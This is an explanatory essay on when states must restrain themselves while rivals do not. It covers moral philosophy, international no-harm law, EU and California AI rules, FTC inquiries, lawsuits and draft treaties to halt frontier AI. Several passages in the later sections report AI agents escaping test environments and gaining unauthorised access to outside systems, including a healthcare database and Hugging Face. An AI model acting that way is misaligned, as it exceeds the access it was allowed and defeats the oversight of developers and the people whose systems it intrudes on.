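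Valentini shows why this matters with the example of Carl, a disabled man who has paid Jenny's company to deliver his food. Carl can demand the food, and the state may force Jenny to deliver it. If Carl is instead a hungry stranger whom Jenny meets abroad, she may act wrongly by ignoring him, but he can only ask for her help. If Dworkin's duty to mitigate becomes a duty of beneficence whenever most states shirk it, nobody can demand that states fulfil it, and his imagined court could not enforce it in the conditions that made it urgent.

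Valentini's argument is strongest against small contributors who cannot affect what others do, but large states often can. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy's announcement was only one cause of the treaty, but it carried little risk because he could resume testing if the Soviet Union did. A government that expects others to refuse should at least consider whether such an offer would change their minds.

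A duty to help build can therefore be defeated too, but usually less easily. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that restrains itself alone ends up worse off, however sincere it is. But it may lose almost nothing by making a conditional offer, so even a small chance that others will respond can justify making one.

### How much to do when others do less

Some rules do good even if only a few follow them. Suppose ten equally rich and equally polluting countries should cut their combined emissions by 100 million tonnes a year, but five refuse. Each tonne the other five cut still reduces warming a little. Should those five cut 10 million tonnes each, or 20 million to make up for the countries that refuse?

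Liam Murphy, who later helped to finish Dworkin's article, would say 10 million if their duty was one of beneficence. *The demands of beneficence* (Murphy 1993) proposed that a principle of beneficence should not demand more of people as others comply less. Under this proposal, each person must do what is best, but only up to the sacrifice that would be necessary if everyone complied. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argued that the problem with utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on people who comply when others don't, rather than that it demands so much.

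Murphy's limit does not permit anyone to do less than their original share. In the missile example, however, it would plausibly excuse a state from restraining itself alone. A state that restrains itself ends up with 4 if the others do the same and 0 if they don't, so their non-compliance leaves a restrained state much worse off.

The people who need help may find this limit hard to accept. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that they should not have to suffer for other people's failures either, and that they usually have far more to lose than those who could help. For example, a low-lying island floods just as badly whether the missing emissions cuts were one state's responsibility or another's.

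In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska test Murphy's principle with a case adapted from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and each of ten adults on the shore could rescue them all. Nine of the adults walk away. Most people think the remaining adult must rescue more than a one-child share, though Murphy allows that his principle may not cover some special emergencies. Kugelberg and Stemplowska also ask when the shares become fixed. If one adult arrives twenty seconds after another, any moment for dividing up the children seems arbitrary. And if one adult quickly saves all ten, the other nine no longer have to save one each, so what others do already affects each person's duty.

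They conclude that rescuing people when others fail to help may require accepting some unfairness. This seems right when the need is serious and the extra burden is modest. On this view, willing countries would have to make some of the cuts that others refused to make, though they could fairly demand compensation from those countries. This conclusion does not help much with the missiles, because a state cannot make up for its rival's refusal to disarm by disarming twice as much itself.

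### Why part of an ideal can be worse than none

A government that cannot achieve the ideal alone has a general reason to distrust the strategy of getting as close as possible by following every part of the ideal standard within its control. According to the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956, if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer desirable.

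Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate the idea with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. A patient needs pill A to stop a pain, and pill B to stop the severe nausea that pill A causes. If the pharmacy has no pill B, she should not take pill A. Taking one pill is closer to the ideal than taking none, but the nausea is worse than the pain.

Suppose an ideal arms treaty requires states to destroy their missiles and publish the locations of their military bases so that inspectors can visit them. If a rival keeps its missiles, a state that publishes the locations gives that rival a list of targets. Publishing them is a good idea only as part of a treaty that both sides keep.

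In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) summarises the theory of second best as holding that the effect of any single policy change depends on its context. The theory therefore does not show that partial progress is always bad. A state that trains inspectors or improves its export controls may do some good whatever its rivals do. Lipsey was replying to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought that governments that cannot work out the true second best should often meet the ideal conditions piecemeal.

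Philosophers have usually applied the theory of second best to policies and assumed that it does not affect their basic principles. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens (2020) argues that it also affects which principles we should try to put into practice. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz questions whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that we should not get as close to an ideal as we can. The answer depends largely on what "close" means. The patient who takes neither pill has followed less of her prescription, but she is arguably closer to being well. Likewise, a state that keeps its bases secret follows fewer of the treaty's rules but may be closer to the peace the treaty was meant to bring.

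### Predicting one's own failure

Governments may also doubt their own future compliance. Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In the version retold in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019), Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome. The question is whether he should accept.

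Actualists say no, because they judge an action by what would actually happen if he did it. Possibilists say yes, because he is capable of writing the review, and so accepting is part of the best thing he could do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that each answer has a serious drawback. Possibilists tell Procrastinate to accept even if failing to write the review would be disastrous. Actualists seem to let people escape duties by having bad characters. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody. If he is choosing only what to do today, actualists have to say that he should kill the one.

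Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, defended actualism but tried to keep what was attractive about the possibilist answer. They thought Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to accept and write the review. These claims are compatible because they concern different sets of options. He should decline when the only options are yes and no, and accept and write when the options are whole courses of action. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they add that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, accepting would lead to a review, so the reason for declining would disappear.

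Many possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he won't write. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, similarly distinguish two moral senses of "ought". On these views, he can be right to decline and still deserve criticism for being someone who wouldn't write if he accepted.

Canada was in a similar position when it ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2002. It missed its target by a wide margin and announced its withdrawal in 2011. Suppose its government could have foreseen this. A possibilist would ask only whether Canada could have met the target. An actualist would ask whether its broken promise did more harm than staying out would have, which is much harder to determine, since its membership may have encouraged other countries to join.

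Estlund (2020) argues in *Precis of Utopophobia* that a society's unwillingness to be just does not make it unable to be just. If Bill dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb, he still has a duty to take it there, and the same would be true if everyone were like him. So a government cannot excuse itself from a climate treaty by pointing to its own voters' selfishness. Another country's unwillingness is different, because it can change what the government's own restraint would achieve.

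Suppose justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but the society would not comply if it built them. Estlund thinks it arguably has no duty to build them. He calls the requirement to build and comply non-concessive, because it makes no allowance for wrongdoing. A requirement not to build, given that people will not comply, is concessive, because it arises only because the society is failing to meet the non-concessive one.

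There may still be a duty to help build a regime with effective penalties, because building it can change whether states comply, as it does in the missile example. Estlund's society would ignore its institutions even after building them, so his warning applies to regimes that depend on goodwill that does not exist. For example, a missile ban with no inspectors might do harm if honest governments relied on it while others cheated.

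A government that rightly refuses to join such a ban does not meet the ideal standard by refusing. *A Little Bit Utopian?* (Crooked Timber, 2013) quotes Estlund making the same point about justice, that a concession is still a concession even when we ought to make it.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

If both states build missiles because each correctly expects the other to, it is hard to say which of them has done wrong. Estlund gives an example with the same structure. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would make the death agonising. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice should not operate, since Patch will not be there to stitch, and Patch has no wound to stitch because Slice has not operated. Yet many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient.

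Estlund's solution is a "plural requirement", which no single person has a duty to meet. It ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches. If Slice cuts, Patch must stitch, and if Patch is going to stitch, Slice must cut. When both play golf, neither violates a duty of his own, but something that ought to happen does not happen.

A rule that both states should forgo the missile could be a requirement of this kind. It would then be a true moral standard without requiring either state to forgo the missile alone. Some people will find it strange that a moral requirement could exist without anyone having to obey it. Estlund agrees that this is puzzling, but he doubts that the patient's complaint can be explained by a duty that one of the doctors has broken.

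His example leaves out that real doctors would try to coordinate. Slice could telephone Patch, offer to operate if Patch will come, or look for someone else to stitch. If Slice never tried, the patient has an ordinary complaint against him. Governments can nearly always contact each other in this way, so two states that both proceed may each have broken a duty to help build cooperation, even if neither had a duty to stop alone.

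### Acts that are wrong whatever others do

A calculation of payoffs leaves out a lot of what matters to duty. The missile example considered only what each state gets for itself. An adviser who cared equally about both states, and could add their payoffs together, would give different advice. In the prisoner's dilemma, lone restraint produces a total of 5 (0 + 5), more than the 4 (2 + 2) produced when both proceed, so she would always recommend restraint, even though a state always gets less for itself by restraining itself than by proceeding. In the assurance game, she would recommend restraint whenever the chance that the other state restrains itself exceeds one sixth, rather than two thirds. Few people think a government must treat a hostile rival's gains as equal to its own citizens' losses, but that is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the payoffs.

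A more basic objection is that some acts are wrong whatever anyone else does. Captured soldiers have a right not to be murdered even if their own side murders its prisoners. Similarly, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a state suspend a treaty after another party seriously breaches it, but not the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. Rawls also found it plausible that duties not to harm outweigh duties to do good. Murphy's limit applies only to duties of beneficence, because each person has an individual duty not to harm others.

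People sometimes defend doing something harmful by saying that somebody worse will do it if they don't. Arms dealers have long argued this way, and some AI developers now make a similar argument about their competitors. Even if stopping would not prevent the harm, it does not follow that the victims have no complaint against the person who harms them, just as a hired killer is not innocent because his client had a second killer ready.

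Nuclear deterrence is a harder case because people disagree about whether it belongs with these acts. Some philosophers think threatening to kill millions of civilians is wrong in itself, so a state must give up the threat even if its rival keeps its own. Others think the threat is permissible if it is the best way to prevent a war. Philosophers who hold the first view would require a state to disarm even if its payoff for disarming alone is 0, though they may well allow it time to dismantle the weapons safely.

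A government may have no duty to give up an activity if others continue it, but it can still have a duty not to harm people while carrying it on. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and fallout reached the people living on Rongelap, another atoll to the east. The Soviet Union was also developing hydrogen bombs, which may have given the United States a reason to continue its programme but did not excuse leaving people on Rongelap for about two days after the fallout began.

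## Duties that existing law already places on states and companies

The duty not to harm others while carrying on a dangerous activity is also part of international law, and it does not depend on an imagined court. The International Court of Justice traces it to an arbitration over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States brought the claim against Canada, and both governments agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided the harm is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing".

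In its first case, the Court stated the rule more broadly, holding that no state may knowingly let its territory be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 they held Albania responsible because it watched that coast so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody.

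In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities that significantly damage another state's environment, and that it must assess the likely effects of a risky industrial project beforehand. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising a large mill on the river the two countries share. But it also found that Argentina had not proved that the mill was harming the river, so the mill kept running.

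The legal standard of due diligence requires states to make a reasonable effort to prevent harm, but not to succeed. A government that licensed a factory carefully and inspected it often may have done its duty even if the factory explodes, while one that never sent an inspector probably has not. The effort that counts as reasonable depends on a state's actual circumstances, so a lawyer can apply the standard without assuming that every other state obeys it.

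### The 2025 climate opinion

The Trail case concerned harm from one smelter in one valley. Climate change has no single source, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe one another regarding it. Some governments argued that the no-harm rule covers only direct cross-border harm. According to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), some high-emitting countries also argued that the climate treaties took precedence in defining what they owed. In July 2025 the judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They held that the rule applies even when many states and companies together cause the harm and it is hard to identify any one state's share.

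Under the opinion, due diligence requires a government to seek out the scientific information it needs and to assess risks before it approves major projects. It may also have to notify and consult other states. It must not ignore plausible signs of danger merely because the science is uncertain. More capable states must do more, and the required effort rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. A lawyer may also look at current standards, including non-binding ones, to judge what is reasonable.

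Most emissions come from private activity, and the Court held that a state must regulate private operators, monitor their compliance and enforce its rules. According to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's commentary, the judges did not treat a company's emissions as the state's own conduct, but they found that the state can be responsible for failing to regulate the company with due diligence.

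The judges also said that customary international law binds states outside the climate treaties. Such a state may meet its customary duties by cooperating as fully as the treaty members do. If it does not cooperate, it has to show that its policies satisfy those duties. This matters because the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

The Court also found that states have a customary duty to cooperate. They need not conclude any treaty, but they must make "good faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms" of collective action. This is a duty to help build, in the terms used earlier, and the Court derived it from UN declarations, treaties and state practice rather than from an ideal standard. The advisory opinion does not bind states, though Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* calls such opinions highly persuasive.

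### Whether the rule covers frontier AI

The no-harm rule clearly covers some effects of AI. Emissions from generating electricity for data centres, for example, fall under the climate opinion like any others. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* applies the rule to 247 data-centre projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It is much less clear whether the rule covers what the AI systems themselves do.

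In November 2026 four American nonprofits sued the leading developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside computers. In one, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. BBC News, which the complaint cites, reported that the agent was OpenAI's. The facts resemble those of the Trail Smelter case because in both, a private company in one country ran an activity that intruded on another.

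Lawyers who want to extend the duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm beyond pollution can rely on *Corfu Channel*, which did not involve pollution and in which the judges spoke of the rights of other states in general. In *Duties Owed*, Walton uses the duty to fill a gap in the law on low-intensity cyberattacks. If the duty covers an attack by hackers, it should presumably also cover the same attack by a company's runaway software.

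The main objection is that the Court's detailed account of due diligence concerns the environment. From 1978 to 2006, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, worked on harm from lawful but hazardous activities, according to a United Nations history of the project. Its articles on prevention apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Harm from an AI-designed pathogen or from an AI agent shutting down a power grid might fit that description, but harm from copied medical records probably would not.

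Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. More than a dozen, including France, Germany and Japan, say that it does. Others, including the United States, say that too few states have acted as if it were law. UN reports describe it as a voluntary norm. The American view carries particular weight because many leading AI developers are American, and the practice of specially affected states counts for more in forming customary international law.

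Foreseeability is easier to show than it was a few years ago, because the American government has been warned. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Under the Court's approach, a danger that severe would demand great care even at a much lower probability. But Amodei's number is one person's judgement about a vague outcome, whereas governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line. Intrusions by escaped agents are a firmer basis for a duty because they have already happened, so a government that does nothing cannot claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

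Causation is easier to establish for some AI harms than for others. Investigators can often use logs to trace an AI agent's intrusion to one company, whereas nobody can trace a tonne of carbon dioxide that way. It would be much harder to hold a state responsible if someone abroad downloaded a model with freely available weights, altered it and used it to plan an attack, because several people's decisions would lie between the developer and the victims.

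A claimant does not always have to prove harm. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a border river without assessing its environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had not shown that the road caused significant harm. The duty to prevent a catastrophe may be weaker in this respect. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court held in 2007 that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. If judges treated AI the same way, a government could take a grave risk and, if no catastrophe followed, be responsible only for failing to assess that risk.

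Figueroa (2025) objects more generally, in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, that international law places the burden on states, while a handful of companies hold much of the power over AI and many governments lack the staff and money to supervise them. This is a serious problem for a country where a foreign developer only hires contractors or sells its product. It is less serious for the United States and China, the states from which due diligence requires the most, because they have the leading developers within their jurisdiction and the means to regulate them.

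The case seems fairly good that a state hosting frontier developers has a modest duty to find out what their systems can do, supervise them and warn other states of serious dangers. The case for a duty to stop frontier development is weak, because a duty to make reasonable efforts rarely requires a ban. Australia could not get a ruling from the International Court of Justice on either question without American consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

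### After signature and before ratification

A treaty can create a duty before it comes into force. Signing a treaty often commits a state only to consider ratifying it, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids the signatory to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to take effect, unless the wait becomes unduly long.

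Defeating a treaty's purpose is worse than doing something the treaty will later prohibit. Suppose two states sign an agreement to return looted paintings. A state that leaves the paintings on its museum's walls can still return them after it ratifies, but burning them would make the agreement pointless.

This test would be harder to apply to a treaty that capped the size of AI training runs. Several groups have drafted such treaties. A government that let a company train one more model above the cap before the treaty took effect could still obey the cap afterward, so perhaps it would not have defeated the treaty's purpose. But if the purpose was to keep anyone from having a system that capable, the extra model might defeat it, because others could copy or steal the model and no government could be sure of destroying every copy. Drafters could avoid this dispute by listing what signatories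 must not do before the treaty takes effect.

A state can easily end the duty that comes with signing a treaty. The United States signed the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000. In May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN that the United States did not intend to join and had no legal obligations arising from its signature.

Article 18 also places few limits on signatories when a treaty is vague. In September 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. Figueroa describes it as the first binding AI agreement with a global focus, but finds that its 36 articles mostly repeat accepted ideas such as transparency and human dignity. It is difficult to think of a training run that would defeat the purpose of such a convention.

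Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is still useful to a government that fears restraining itself while its rivals do not. By signing a treaty together, rivals can each accept a limited duty now, while most of the treaty's obligations apply only after ratification. The rule places no duty on a state that has not signed, so a consent theorist can easily accept it.

### What developers must do in Europe and California

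The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. All these companies must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

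These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The fine for a breach can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counted only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models.

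The first test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, states that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), it was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and formal proceedings could open that month.

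Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's duties depend on a model being on the European market, while both incidents began in testing. This could be a large gap if developers have not released the most dangerous systems.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, pays more attention to unreleased systems. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The larger developers must:

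- publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, with a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers. Larger developers face a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

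California's SB 53 lets a company decide most of what its safety framework contains. The company breaks the law if it skips tests it promised, but it may promise only weak ones. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to make companies keep their promises than to make them safe, which gives cautious companies a reason to make modest promises.

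American negligence law can require more of a company than it has promised. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather forecast, but few tug owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may lag behind what is reasonable. A developer sued over an accident could also lose if it had skipped a cheap precaution that none of its rivals took, and a court could look at voluntary standards to decide what was reasonable. The expected benefit would have to justify the expense, and the claimant would have to show that the precaution would have prevented the injury. Domestic law can therefore already require a company to act before its competitors do, at least where the precaution works whether or not they copy it.

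### When a voluntary promise acquires legal force

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety, but federal law has prohibited misleading consumers since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury.

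Privacy law shows how a voluntary promise can become legally binding. For years few American companies had to publish a privacy policy, but once a company had published one, the FTC could sue it for breaking its own terms. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted an order to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

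A safety promise could work the same way. Suppose a developer advertises that it never releases a model before an outside laboratory has tested it, and then releases one untested. Even if nothing obliged it to use the laboratory, customers who paid for a tested product did not get one. The FTC would find it harder to act on a statement that the company "aims" to test its models, or on a promise about catastrophic risk that no ordinary subscriber had relied on. A commitment that depends on what competitors do is harder still to break, since the developer can say that its condition was met.

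The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported the inquiry a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In mid-October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed that the agency had demanded documents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each demand was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. At that stage it was gathering evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law.

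Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the inquiry could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. His leading example is a test in which Anthropic told its model it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had left the machines online. That instruction could help show that Anthropic's safeguards fell short of what it had told the public, though the instruction would not itself deceive customers because it was not a promise to them.

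Florida is already pursuing a similar theory. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in June for misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. After the request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had halted training of its strongest models until it could add further safeguards. If OpenAI resumed training without them, Florida's lawyers could cite that statement too.

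### Suing over the danger itself

On 12 November, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they accuse the companies of endangering public health, interfering with property such as computer systems, and creating a public nuisance. The nonprofits quote executives at length, mainly to show that the companies knew of the danger, and do not rest their case on a broken promise.

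Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits' complaint challenges: letting AI systems improve themselves, building systems that match or exceed human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

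The plaintiffs must first show that they are entitled to sue. California lets private parties use this law only if they have lost money or property. These groups say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that the state's supreme court accepted in 2023 when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. They seem to have a better claim about hacking, which is already a crime, than about self-improving AI, which no statute forbids. A judge may be reluctant to halt an industry over harms that have not yet happened, and might well leave that decision to the legislature, much as Dworkin's imagined court would have to let a legislature set the amount of foreign aid.

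Even if the plaintiffs won, the order would bind only the companies they had sued. Developers elsewhere could continue, so the judge would have to consider whether stopping some of them made the public safer. The five companies cannot simply solve this by agreeing to slow down. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026) reported an antitrust suit that accuses four developers of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. However, American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, so developers that want a common limit can ask a government to impose it.

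## Draft treaties to limit frontier AI, and whom they would bind

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the danger of AI systems escaping human control, published the fullest draft of a treaty to limit frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, perhaps for decades. The researchers think that building superintelligence before learning to control it would plausibly lead to human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify the halt.

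### What the draft prohibits

The main limit is on the computing used to train a model. States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. Some models that anyone can already download exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model with that much computing.

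A limit on computing would soon become ineffective by itself. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations could match today's run of 10^24 in a little over four years, since 3^4 is 81. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to monitor. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative.

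One draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and medium-sized firms as well as frontier developers.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, though they could admit others. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement cannot work without these two states, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They do not specify exactly when the restrictions should end, but suggest waiting until alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has had years of successes. They accept that neither government is willing to sign yet, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

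### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore depends heavily on states that may never join. Members would offer these states security and access to AI infrastructure, and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from those that stayed out. If a state was working towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, in serious cases, use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work.

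Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates obligations for a state outside it only if that state accepts them expressly and in writing. If Brazil never joined a treaty that banned training models with 10^25 operations or more, and a company in São Paulo trained one, neither Brazil nor the company would have broken the treaty.

Members could agree to stop selling chips to Brazil without its consent, because the agreement would bind only them. Members of the Montreal Protocol similarly agreed to stop trading ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders, which gave outsiders a reason to join, and eventually every state did. Broader sanctions are also often lawful. When Nicaragua sued the United States, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not broken the customary rule against intervention by cutting off trade and aid.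 But the court also found that the trade embargo violated a friendship treaty between the two countries, so Brazil might have a complaint under its own trade agreements.

Disrupting the company's work is harder to justify. International law lets a state take countermeasures, which are peaceful acts that would otherwise be illegal, but only against a state that has breached a duty owed to it. Brazil would owe the coalition no duty under the treaty. Its duty of due diligence under customary law would require reasonable care, but not a particular limit on computing. Bombing the data centre would need the Security Council's authorisation or a plausible claim of self-defence, and most lawyers would not accept a claim based on what a model might one day be able to do.

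Scher and colleagues point out that states have intervened before to stop breaches of arms control agreements, but the precedents are not encouraging. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq because it suspected Iraq of seeking nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas the draft allows for disrupting states that have made no commitment.

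The Security Council could legally bind states that do not join the treaty. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and in 2004 the Council used this power to require all states to adopt laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A consent theorist can accept such a decision because states consented to the Charter. Even with support from the United States and China, a resolution would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and France, Russia or the United Kingdom could veto it. The draft's limits might also become customary law over many years, but that would require states outside the treaty to start following them as law.

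### When members could leave

Most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end eventually, but few explain how. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None specifies when its purpose will have been achieved, and they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement much like the November 2025 draft, that some states with weaker AI stay out, and that no member can switch off another's chips. On these assumptions, a state's main reason to comply is that a violation would damage its reputation. He adds that a good reputation is worth more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which is uncertain. In the missile example, damage to reputation would be a penalty of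 unknown size. If it is small, it will make states comply only when they already trust one another fairly well.

He recommends limits for a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for relaxing them. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre project took about that long to build. If an outsider bought enough chips to match the leading states and began to build, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it.

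The right to withdraw makes the agreement more attractive to join but weakens the main reason Finke gives for complying. A state that leaves by the agreed procedure has broken no promise, so its reputation may suffer little. Members may also dispute whether the circumstances were extraordinary, as they did when North Korea left the NPT.

Without a withdrawal clause, a member might try to leave by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, which Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes allows. One likely case, according to Finke, is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and governments that had negotiated over this danger could hardly claim they had not foreseen it. A clear withdrawal clause would be safer than relying on Article 62.

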